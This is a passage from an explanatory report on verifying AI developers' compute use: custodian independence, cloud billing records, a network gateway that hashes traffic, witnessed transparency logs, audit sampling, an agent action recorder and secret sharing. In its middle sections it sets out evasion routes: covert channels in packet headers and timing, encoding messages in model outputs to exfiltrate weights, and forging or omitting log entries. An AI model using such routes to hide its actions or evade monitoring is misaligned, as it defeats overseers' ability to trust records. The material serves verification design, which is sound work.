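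| Staff movement | The audit firm's keyholder is negotiating for a job at the cloud provider | 2 |
| Legal jurisdiction | All five are in one country | 5 |
| Cloud host | The audit firm and the non-profit store readable shares with the cloud provider | 3 |
| Software supplier | All five use the same program to store their shares | 5 |
| Administrator accounts | The cloud provider can use the audit firm's account, and through it the university's share | 3 |
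| Replacement | The developer can replace anyone except the regulator | 4 |

In six of the nine checks, one party controls more than two shares, the limit for any one party in a 3-of-5 scheme. The problem is worse than the table shows, because one party can combine different routes. The cloud provider has its own share, can read those of the audit firm and the non-profit because it hosts them, and can use the university's through the audit firm's account. This gives it control of four shares, although no single check gives it more than three. If the developer keeps the encrypted logs on the same cloud, the provider can open them alone.

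These links are easy to remove. The audit firm and the non-profit can move their shares to devices on their own premises, and the university can cancel the audit firm's permission and handle its own share. The cloud provider then holds only one share, though it may still have influence over the audit firm's keyholder. That person should give up either the key or the job talks. The ownership check may still need a closer look, because a cloud provider can hold a stake in the developer.

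Separating custodians by jurisdiction is harder. If no country may have more than two of the five custodians, they must be spread across at least three countries, and the governments must not be able to obtain shares through one another's courts. A developer may also object to a foreign regulator holding part of the key to its research records. Similarly, if no more than two custodians may use the same key-storage program, at least three programs are needed, although Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that even separately written programs would share some faults.

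The developer's power to choose and replace four custodians adds little risk of unauthorised reading, since the developer already knows what its logs contain. It does make withholding easier, because the developer could install three custodians who would refuse to open the logs. If the regulator had this power instead, it could install two friendly custodians and, with its own share, read all the logs. It would be safer to require both the developer and the regulator to approve any replacement.

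Even with all these repairs, the audit firm would get no more than a 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the developer pays it. If the firm searches the logs with AI tools and will not disclose which ones, it gets at most a 1 for shared technology and therefore at most a 1 overall. The evidence cannot get more than a 2 either, because the developer compiles each log itself and could invent entries before publishing the hash.

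## Recording compute use at the data centre

If a compute log has false or missing entries when the developer hashes it, separating the log's custodians does not solve the problem. The remedy is a second record of the same chips' use, kept by someone the developer does not control.

### Four possible record keepers

A record of compute use could come from the developer, the cloud provider, the chip, or an outside party with a device on the data centre's network. The four records would cover different things and have different gaps.

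| Source of the record | What it can contain | What could be missing or false |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every job, with its code, data and purpose | Whatever the developer leaves out or invents |
| Cloud provider | Which chips a customer rented, for how long, and often how hard they worked | The content of the job, work on other providers' chips, and anything the provider agrees to hide |
| Chip | Traces of the programs that ran on it | Work on chips without this feature, and everything if someone steals the chip's signing key or the maker builds in a flaw |
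| Outside party with a network device | Hashes of the data that crosses the monitored cables | Work whose results stay inside the building, and data on any cable without a device |

The provider's record and the developer's can be compared by counting operations, the single calculations that a chip performs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call this *compute accounting*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

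operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips,

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves.

Suppose the developer rents 50,000 chips for the whole of March, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The provider's bill shows 37.2 million chip-hours, but the jobs in the developer's log add up to only 30 million. At 40% utilisation, the missing 7.2 million chip-hours are enough for about 10²⁵ operations. The chips may have been idle during those hours, but an auditor would know to investigate them.

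*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the same subtraction to rule out a violation. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders check the registry, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

The subtraction fails if the developer exaggerates how long its declared jobs took. If it logged 30 million chip-hours on the basis of 30% utilisation, but the chips actually achieved 40%, the same jobs needed only 22.5 million. The other 7.5 million, more than the gap an auditor would see, could have gone to a hidden run. To catch this, someone has to re-run some of the declared jobs and measure how many chip-hours they need. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing so in a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which they say would be difficult.

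An electricity meter is a cheaper but weaker outside check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter that nobody can tamper with and an operator who controls everything else, including the numbers the chips multiply, their clock speeds and what they do when idle. The outsider sees only total power, not how much of it goes to overheads or how much energy each operation takes. A meter reading also cannot show whether the declared job is the one that ran.

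Having the chip make the records would shift reliance from the cloud provider to the chip's maker. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key could fake the location it reports. A stolen key could also be used to fake a signed log. If all the chips come from one company, a single design flaw could compromise all their records.

### The cloud provider as record keeper

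Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud providers a formal role in AI regulation, in which they would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the easiest of these, since providers already collect usage data to send bills, manage their machines and meet service agreements. Regulators could use the records to follow trends in AI development, link large customers to real legal entities, and find out who was responsible after an incident.

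The records differ in how easily a customer could falsify them. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of the identity information they give, such as names and billing addresses. Billing data on hardware and hours are very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Measurements such as power use and traffic between machines fall in between, because customers could distort them by changing how their jobs run, but this would probably slow the jobs.

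Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so they must infer the kind of job from these measurements. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error results in a false accusation to a regulator. A provider's log is therefore good evidence of how much computing a customer bought, but weaker evidence of what the customer did with it. A customer can also divide a training run among several providers, none of which would see the total.

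All of this assumes that the provider is honest. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider has "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when it is also the developer or a close partner of the developer. Their examples, from early 2024, were OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon, and they also listed Google Cloud as a partner of Anthropic.

Judging any of these pairs today requires knowing the current size of the provider's stake in the developer and the developer's share of the provider's cloud revenue. The stake gains value if the developer's models succeed, and the provider could lose the revenue if a regulator stopped a training run. A provider that sold its stake would still have a motive to protect that revenue. A provider that also develops AI has a further conflict. In 2024 Google hosted Anthropic and competed with it, so it could have gained from reading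 Anthropic's logs as well as from hiding an awkward entry in them.

Some developers have no separate provider. Heim and colleagues name Google, which builds data centres for its own products, and Meta, which mainly uses its computing power internally. They argue that a company should not escape oversight by calling its use internal. But bringing such a company under the rules does not create a second record keeper, because the same firm keeps both the provider's log and the developer's log and can forge both.

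For closely tied firms, Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves. Outside reviewers need evidence that the provider did not write. In the audits of cloud use that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the provider collects the logs and bills, calculates the operations and cross-checks the totals before reporting to the government or an auditor. These audits would not supply independent evidence, because the cross-check would not catch a provider that falsified the logs and bills to match.

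Inspectors who visit the building can count the chips, but a determined operator can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to read the labels and also check that the equipment works.

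### What the law requires of providers

The US government came close to giving providers a record-keeping role in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed that providers identify foreign customers and report when one trained a very large model. It left domestic developers to report their own training runs, but Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records of those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

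US export controls now contain the nearest equivalents to a requirement that data centres record compute use. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, requires data centres approved as Data Center Validated End Users to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An inventory log lists the chips in the building but does not show what ran on them.

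A broader BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that overseas data centres may need a licence to continue providing substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other places. Some existing arrangements must be licensed within 90 days. The law firm expects suppliers and operators to ask for more information about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity. Some companies exempt from new equipment licences must also report monthly. Operators may keep better usage records as a result, but the rule mainly governs who gets access to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can attach conditions on cloud use to a chip export licence, so it could probably use such a condition to demand a compute log from a particular foreign provider.

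According to Heim and colleagues, data centres in the European Union with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity must report their energy performance, including power use and data traffic. A comparable US environmental reporting bill, covering AI data centres above 50 megawatts, was still before Congress in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Annual energy totals could reveal a very large discrepancy, but not a single hidden job.

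None of these measures creates a general duty to record which jobs run on which chips. China or another country may have such a duty, and a contract can impose one anywhere. Without one, a provider decides what to record and how long to keep it. An auditor who arrives nine months after the March run may then find that the detailed measurements no longer exist.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a record that does not depend on the operator's honesty. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit between a data centre's network and the outside world and hash everything that enters or leaves. It would serve both the operator, who fears that an outside *verifier* will steal its secrets, and the verifier, who fears that the operator will smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

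Data travels through a network in packets. Each packet has a *header*, with addresses and other technical details, and a *payload*, which is the content. An outgoing packet goes through the following process.

1. **A joint coin flip.** Before the packet arrives, the operator's machine and the verifier's machine each choose a random number and send the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. The machines prepare these results in bulk and use them in a fixed order.

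2. **Cleaning.** A component called an *active warden* overwrites the parts of the header where the operator could hide a message. Choosing between just two port numbers (the numbers that identify each end of a connection) would convey one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The warden sets unused fields to zero. Other fields must stay unpredictable, or attackers could hijack the connection, so the warden fills them from the coin flip.

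3. **Retiming.** The gaps between packets could also carry a code. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

4. **Hashing.** A processor hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. The operator keeps the payloads.

5. **Mutual observation.** Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of signals it has reason to doubt. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is reaching the verifier. It also retimes the stream of hashes, in case the hash processor is signalling through delays, and the verifier's own splitter would reveal any hash that the operator changed in the process. Both sides can check that the cleaned headers contain the agreed random numbers.

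Later, the verifier chooses some hashes to check, perhaps at random. The operator sends the matching payloads, and the prompts that produced them, to a secure facility that repeats the computation without showing the verifier the content. If the repeated output has the same hash, the operator has accounted for that traffic.

The splitters remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, which would be hard to find because either side might suspect a hidden flaw in its design or manufacture. The operator and the verifier each watch what comes out of the components the other supplies.

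Hashes can still reveal short messages, because these are easy to guess. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of only around 200,000, so a hash of one token in a predictable wrapper would hide nothing from the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or having each hash cover many packets, such as 100.

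Hashing packets in larger groups also reduces the verifier's storage. For 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, with a separate hash for every token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of payloads. One hash per 100 packets would reduce the verifier's hashes to 2 petabytes a year. They estimate that the disks for the payloads would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

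The device relies on two demanding assumptions. All traffic must pass through it, so someone has to guard the building against an extra cable, a radio transmitter or an employee who walks out with a disk. The operator must also keep every payload for as long as the agreement requires. An operator could withhold evidence by deleting payloads, but the verifier would still have hashes that the operator could not match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can treat refusal to produce the payloads as a violation in itself.

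Nobody has yet tested a complete device. Cankaya and colleagues base their case on existing parts, such as the network recorders that stock exchanges use, and say the whole design still needs testing and attempts to break it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre. Even if it worked perfectly, the operator could still train an undeclared model inside for months and send nothing out. Model outputs are the largest remaining leak. A model often has several plausible next tokens, and the operator could choose among them to encode a message. Repeating the computation catches most of this, but because of small numerical differences between runs, the operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. At 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits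 per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips run at full load and that the operator completely controls the outputs. Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work that suggests this is practical.

### If the verifier and the operator collude

Cankaya and colleagues consider one operator and one verifier, and do not discuss collusion between them. Judging by the design, collusion would defeat all the safeguards together, because each one lets one side check the other. The two could agree on the "random" numbers in advance, let unhashed traffic through, or replace old hashes with new ones, and nobody else could notice because only they receive the hashes.

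If a developer owns its data centre, the device would still raise the number of parties needed to forge a record from one to two. If the developer rents its chips and the provider also keeps its own honest log, the number rises from two to three, because the developer must corrupt both the provider and the verifier. If the verifier's log replaces the provider's, the number stays at two, and the developer must corrupt the verifier instead of the provider.

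A corrupt verifier could also act alone. It could report that a failed check had succeeded, or falsely accuse an operator of sending a payload that did not match. The operator has its own copy of the hashes, but an outsider could not tell whose copy was genuine. If the verifier had to sign and publish a daily hash of all the hashes it received, neither side could later change its account of which hashes were sent.

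Several verifiers would help if they received separate evidence. Sending one processor's hashes to three verifiers protects against two of them losing or altering the file, but a processor that produced false hashes would mislead all three. Each verifier should instead have its own splitter on the outgoing traffic and its own hash processor. To replace the record, an operator would then need all three verifiers to cooperate, because a single honest one would hold hashes that didn't match the forgery. All three could also join the coin flip, whose result stays random as long as one participant's number is random and everyone commits to a number before anyone reveals theirs.

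The verifiers would still need a rule for disagreements. If one report of a mismatch is enough to start an investigation, a single dishonest verifier can trigger one against an innocent operator. Requiring more reports makes it harder to fabricate a mismatch but easier to suppress a real one, the same trade-off as with key shares. If two of three verifiers must report a mismatch, it takes two dishonest verifiers to fabricate one or to suppress a real one.

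Using three verifiers instead of one adds risk for the operator, which has to watch three streams of hashes for leaks. The extra two also add little if all three share a weak point. All three would miss traffic on a cable that none of them monitors. They would depend on the same guards and the same facility for repeating computations, unless each could inspect the building and observe the checks itself.

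### Which checks survive a corrupt custodian

Baker and colleagues include network devices in a larger scheme for checking compliance with AI agreements between states. The scheme has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own if fully built. The Secure Gateway Device is a version of the second layer, although Baker and colleagues mainly describe devices that intercept data passing between chips. These inter-chip devices could also reveal hidden work whose results never leave the building, and Cankaya and colleagues recommend adding them.

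The layers are only as independent as the people who run them. Sorting them by whose honesty they require gives the following picture.

| Layer | If the operator or cloud provider is corrupt | If the verifier is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Works if the chips resist tampering | Works if someone else can check the chips' records |
| Network devices | Works if the operator cannot add an unmonitored link | Fails unless another verifier has its own device |
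| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared jobs | Works if outsiders secure the sensors and the facility | Fails unless another party can repeat the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Works if an employee who knows is willing to report | Works if the report goes to someone else |
| Interviews with staff | Works if someone tells the truth or lies badly | Fails if the verifier alone conducts them |
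| National intelligence | Works if the agency can find out | Works, but others may be unable to check the findings |

A corrupt verifier that ran the network devices, the sensors and the interviews could disable all three layers. A corrupt chip maker would defeat the first layer but not necessarily the others. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in external devices because some can be fitted to existing chips and their designers can concentrate on security.

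Most of the mechanisms in Scher and Thiergart's survey fit into these layers, including the registry of chip activity, re-running, and secure processors attached to AI chips. In one of their most promising options, inspectors would instead let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to everything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires exchanging little data with the outside, but could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires exchanging a lot. This works without a log or access to the developer's code, but only if nobody secretly removes the restriction, so a corrupt operator would have to get past whoever guards the equipment.

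The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external devices until research makes substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they survey need years of development. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation. How reliable they are depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal those people are, so they are more likely to reveal a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months than one person's edit to a log.

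## Keeping a log that no custodian can rewrite

Publishing the hashes of a compute log protects it only if somebody other than the developer keeps them. If the only list is on the developer's website, the developer can replace the March log and its hash together, and only a reader who saved the original hash can prove it. A *transparency log* is an append-only public list built so that outsiders can catch its operator removing or altering entries. The entries can be hashes, including those from a network device such as the Secure Gateway Device, so the records themselves stay secret.

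### A hash tree with four entries

Transparency logs commonly use a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row covers the two hashes below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for logs of web certificates. Suppose that a log in this format has four entries, which are the hashes a developer published for its compute logs from Monday to Thursday. With H as the hash procedure, the log's operator calculates

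A = H(0, Monday), B = H(0, Tuesday), C = H(0, Wednesday), D = H(0, Thursday)

P = H(1, A, B), Q = H(1, C, D)

R = H(1, P, Q).

The labels 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. R is the *root*. The operator signs it together with the number of entries and the time, and this signed statement is the *tree head*. If someone changes Monday's entry, A changes, and so do P and R.

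An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the audit firm has Wednesday's entry and the tree head. It calculates C itself, and the operator sends it D and P. The firm calculates Q from C and D, and R from P and Q. If R matches the signed root, Wednesday's entry is in the log. The firm needed only two hashes from the operator, and in a log of a million entries it would need at most 20.

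A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. On Tuesday evening the tree had two entries and its root was P. A reader who saved P needs only Q on Thursday, because H(1, P, Q) should equal the new root. If it does, Monday's and Tuesday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. A reader who saved Wednesday's root needs P, C and D. The reader first checks that H(1, P, C) equals the saved root, then calculates the new root from P, C and D. For a million entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes.

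### Two logs for two audiences

Both proofs work within a single tree, so neither reveals that an operator is keeping two. Suppose the developer wants to hide a training run from the regulator after the audit firm has seen Wednesday's true hash. The operator builds a second tree with a false hash for Wednesday and shows it only to the regulator. Both trees grow normally from then on, and every proof succeeds. The audit firm and the regulator would discover the deception only if they compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, leave the remedy outside their specification, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

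One remedy is to have outside parties, called *witnesses*, sign the log's tree heads. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof that the log's new state extends the earlier one. Readers accept a tree head only if at least k of n named witnesses have signed it.

Two conflicting logs then need k signatures each, or 2k in total. If every witness signed only one log, there would be at most n signatures. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore sign both, which an honest witness would not do. With five witnesses, the rule gives the following results.

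| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both logs | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With k = 3, one corrupt witness is enough. The operator shows one log to two honest witnesses and the other log to the remaining two, and the corrupt witness supplies the third signature for each. With k = 4, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses. If k is no more than half of n, the operator can deceive everyone without corrupting any witness.

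Withstanding the same number of failures takes more witnesses than key holders. Suppose an arrangement must withstand f corrupt witnesses and, separately, b witnesses who do not sign. Then k can be at most n − b, and 2k − n must be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 2b + f + 1. Withstanding two of each takes seven witnesses with k = 5, whereas a decryption key needs only five custodians with a threshold of three.

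The rule holds only if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the audit firm relies on one group of five and the regulator on another, the operator can show each group a different log. A witness also needs a reliable record of what it has signed. If it restores its computer from an old backup, it may honestly sign a second log that branches off after the backup. A new witness has no earlier tree head to compare with, so its first signature proves little. Showing different logs is much riskier for the operator if witnesses publish what they sign, because the honest ones can notice that their tree heads conflict.

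With four-of-five witnessing, the operator of the hypothetical compute log would need three corrupt witnesses to give the regulator a different history. Witnessing would not make it harder to forge entries before publication, because the witnesses check only that the tree has grown correctly and have no information about which jobs ran.

### Certificate Transparency

*Certificate Transparency* is the public log system for web certificates. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a certain website. A careless or hacked authority can certify an impostor's key without the site owner's knowledge. Authorities therefore submit each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the certificate to the log's tree within a set time. Site owners can then check the logs for certificates they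 didn't order.

Chrome enforces this by rejecting public certificates without enough timestamps. Timestamps inside a certificate must come from two different logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two different operators must have issued the timestamps. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without an updated list of approved logs.

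Chrome used to require a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that the two-operator rule would replace that requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Google still decides which logs count. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, new operators assert that they are organisationally independent of existing ones and must report any change. Google also tests whether each log is append-only and looks the same to every observer, which is part of what witnesses would do.

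To hide a false certificate that Chrome would accept, an attacker would normally need a certificate authority and two log operators. If the authority runs one of the logs, two parties are enough. DigiCert, for example, issues certificates and operates logs, although DigiCert (2020) described its logs as completely independent of its certificate business.

A DigiCert log called Nessie2025 failed in March 2025 when certificates it had accepted never reached its tree. Blevins (2025) explains in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that the company had set the log's disks to handle 10,000 operations per second, when the load required at least 20,000. Automatic alerts arrived, but nobody acted on them until 31 March because staff received too many alerts, lacked training and had no clear owner for the problem. Google had already told DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing their deadlines.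 DigiCert recommended retiring the log.

Accidents of this kind are the usual reason that logs fail. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 ended the log's useful life. In four cases, a log signed tree heads that contradicted each other, as in the two-audience attack. One operator reused a live log's key for a test log. Another connected a test log to live data, which broke two logs. The fourth case followed a botched recovery. Contradictory tree heads are therefore a reason to investigate, but they are not by themselves evidence of a conspiracy. Ayer recommends that a log issue a timestamp only once the entry is in a signed and stored tree. A developer's compute log should follow the same rule, so that no one holds a receipt for an entry that later disappears.

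Hash trees are also hard to repair. In 2021, one flipped bit in a hash ruined another DigiCert log, Yeti2022, because repairing it would have required finding data that matched the damaged hash. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Existing certificates kept working because they also had timestamps from other logs. A developer could get the same protection by entering each hash in two logs with different operators.

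The second log should also run different software. When a new type of log was introduced, Chrome still required at least one timestamp from the older type, partly in case the new and relatively untested programs all failed together. By November 2025, Chrome's team was considering dropping this requirement (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*).

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design closer to the witness model. Each authority would keep its own log of everything it issues, and outside *cosigners* would check the log and sign it. A certificate would contain their signatures and an inclusion proof. An AI developer could likewise run its own log, as long as it did not also choose all the witnesses.

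### Choosing which records to check

Re-running every declared job to check its entry would take too much compute, and whoever chooses a sample to re-run can make the check unreliable. A corrupt auditor could choose only clean records or warn the developer which records it will request.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, describe a selection method in which neither side makes the choice. Their design is for a market in which owners of idle chips run AI models for strangers and might secretly substitute a cheaper model.

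1. Before a job starts, its signed description names a future round of public randomness, a number that will appear at a known time.
2. After the job, the chip owner and the service that assigned the job sign a receipt and log it before a deadline.
3. The random number appears only after the deadline.
4. Anyone can hash the receipt together with the number and convert the result to a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the published audit rate, an auditor checks the job.

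With an audit rate of 0.01, a receipt that gives 0.0042 goes to an auditor and one that gives 0.31 does not. A missing receipt goes to a dispute process, so nobody can avoid a check by losing a receipt.

For a compute log, the developer would close the month's entries and have the witnesses sign the tree head before learning the random number that selects records for checking. Otherwise, the developer could make a trivial change to any false record due for checking and hash it again. At an audit rate of 1%, the first change would keep the record from being selected 99% of the time. The source of the number would therefore also need vetting, since it could tell the developer the number early or choose one that suits the developer. The custodians could instead generate the number together, using the same kind of joint coin flip as the Secure Gateway Device.

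Anyone can also recalculate which records the auditor should have checked, but the auditor could still report that a false record passed. Lin and Zhang assume that auditors do not collude with the chip owners they check, and suggest having several independent auditors check the same work.

The number of checks determines the chance of catching a falsifier. If a fraction f of the records is false, one random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f. With k now standing for the number of checks, the probability of finding at least one false record is

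1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks detect falsification of 0.1% of the records with 96% probability. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 3,200 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. Detecting rarer falsification with the same probability takes proportionally more checks, about 32,000 if 0.01% of the records are false.

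The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If it does so only with probability d, f becomes df. Lin and Zhang use 0.9 for d in their calculations, which would reduce the 96% to about 94%. At 0.5 it would be about 80%. Checks can also wrongly flag honest records. If this happens once in every 1,000 checks, 3,200 checks of an entirely honest log will produce about three false alarms, and the auditors need a way to resolve them without dismissing real alarms.

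A large training run may also occupy very few records. If it appears as one false entry among a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.32% chance of selecting it. The auditors can avoid this by sampling chip-hours instead of entries. If the entry accounts for 1% of the month's chip-hours, a random sample of 320 chip-hours has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The developer could understate the entry's chip-hours to make it less likely to be sampled, but the developer's total would then fall short of the cloud provider's bill.

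### Missing entries and false entries

A random draw covers only what is in the log. If the developer never enters the March run, no check can select it, and honest witnesses will sign the tree without it. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem by making an unlogged certificate useless in Chrome. Google's rules have since become stricter, and DigiCert (2026) announced that it would comply by logging all its public certificates, including test ones, from June 2026.

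Customers could similarly refuse to buy an AI model unless the hash of its checkpoint was in a log. This would press developers to log the models they sell, but not those they use only internally. Finding an unlogged internal run requires evidence from outside the log, such as the provider's bills or an employee's report.

A record that was false when the developer entered it still has valid proofs. Site owners can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they ordered, but few people outside an AI developer know which jobs it ran. Exposing a false entry therefore depends on the provider's records and on re-running jobs. Both checks may fail if the provider has falsified its records and the developer has made up data to fit the entry.

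*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log for AI agents that has both limitations. The log records each action that an agent takes with its tools. Each entry includes the proposed action, the safety rule that allowed it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect and the hash of the previous entry. The software builds a hash tree from each batch of entries (100 in the main version tested), combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result and publishes the new result on a public blockchain. The blockchain replaces the witnesses because all readers can see the same published value.

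Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The chain of hashes alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the trees revealed all the edits and deletions, but a complete second version of the log escaped detection until the researchers compared it with the blockchain. These tests mostly confirm that the hashing works as designed. The recorder added about 48 microseconds per entry, and the researchers estimated blockchain fees of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network.

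Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the recorder does not aim to keep a complete log. If an agent acts through a tool that is not connected to the recorder, the recorder makes no entry. An operator can also keep an action out of the log before the batch closes, and the gap cannot be detected from the log alone. They suggest running the connection between the agent and its tools on a processor that can prove which code it is running, but they have not built this version.

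The recorder does only slightly better against false entries. An intruder who takes over the agent's computer can write false entries from then on and can also change earlier ones not yet covered by a published value. At one entry per second and 100 entries per batch, that leaves about 100 seconds of entries exposed. An operator who is dishonest from the beginning can falsify every entry, however often values are published. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that people cryptographically sign their approvals, so that the operator cannot invent one without the approver's key or cooperation. The operator also holds the master secret that produces the decryption keys for all the entries. Unless it splits that secret among custodians, it alone decides whether an auditor can read them.

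## Splitting the key that opens the evidence

If a developer holds the only decryption key, it alone decides who reads the records behind its log, even if nobody can rewrite the log. The custodians can take over that decision by holding shares of the key. Cutting the key into five pieces would be a poor way to make the shares, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the rest useless.

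*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even a 3-of-5 rule would take ten locks and six keys per person. Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of locks.

### Three points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². To set up a 3-of-5 threshold, someone picks a curve of this form in which a is the key and b and c are random. They give each of the five custodians the curve's height at a different x. Any three custodians can then work out the curve and its height at x = 0, which is the key.

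The arithmetic is *modulo* a prime number, which means dividing every result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. Suppose the prime is 17, the key is 13 and the curve is f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The five custodians of the hypothetical compute log then receive these shares.

| Custodian | x | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 1 | 25 | 8 |
| Audit firm | 2 | 41 | 7 |
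| University | 3 | 61 | 10 |
| Regulator | 4 | 85 | 0 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 113 | 11 |

To recover the key, each custodian's share sᵢ is multiplied by a number that depends only on who is taking part:

key = Σ sᵢ × Π xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ), with j running over the other participants.

For the first three custodians the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the key is 3·8 − 3·7 + 10 = 13. For the audit firm, the university and the regulator they are 6, −8 and 3. This gives 6·7 − 8·10 + 3·0 = −38, which is also 13 modulo 17, because −38 + 51 = 13.

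Two custodians together learn nothing about the key. The cloud provider and the audit firm can calculate 3·8 − 3·7 = 3, so they know that the key is 3 plus the university's share. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different key, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. In ordinary arithmetic, if b and c were positive whole numbers, the cloud provider's share would be 25, and the provider would know that the key was less than 25.

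A real key has far more than 17 possible values, typically about 10⁷⁷, and the prime must be larger than the key. Each share is at most as long as the key. One custodian can also hold several shares. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three and can sign cheques alone. If the regulator held two shares of the log's key, it would need only one other custodian to recover the key, so a reviewer should count shares as well as custodians.

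### Who creates the key

The person or organization that picks the curve is called the *dealer* and knows the key. Little secrecy is lost if the developer is the dealer, because it already knows what its logs contain. But an audit firm acting as dealer can read every log alone, whatever the threshold.

*Joint key generation* has no single dealer. Each custodian picks a random number, splits it using its own curve, and sends one share to every custodian. Each custodian then adds up the shares it has received. Adding curves also adds their heights at x = 0, so these totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of all the random numbers and which nobody has calculated.

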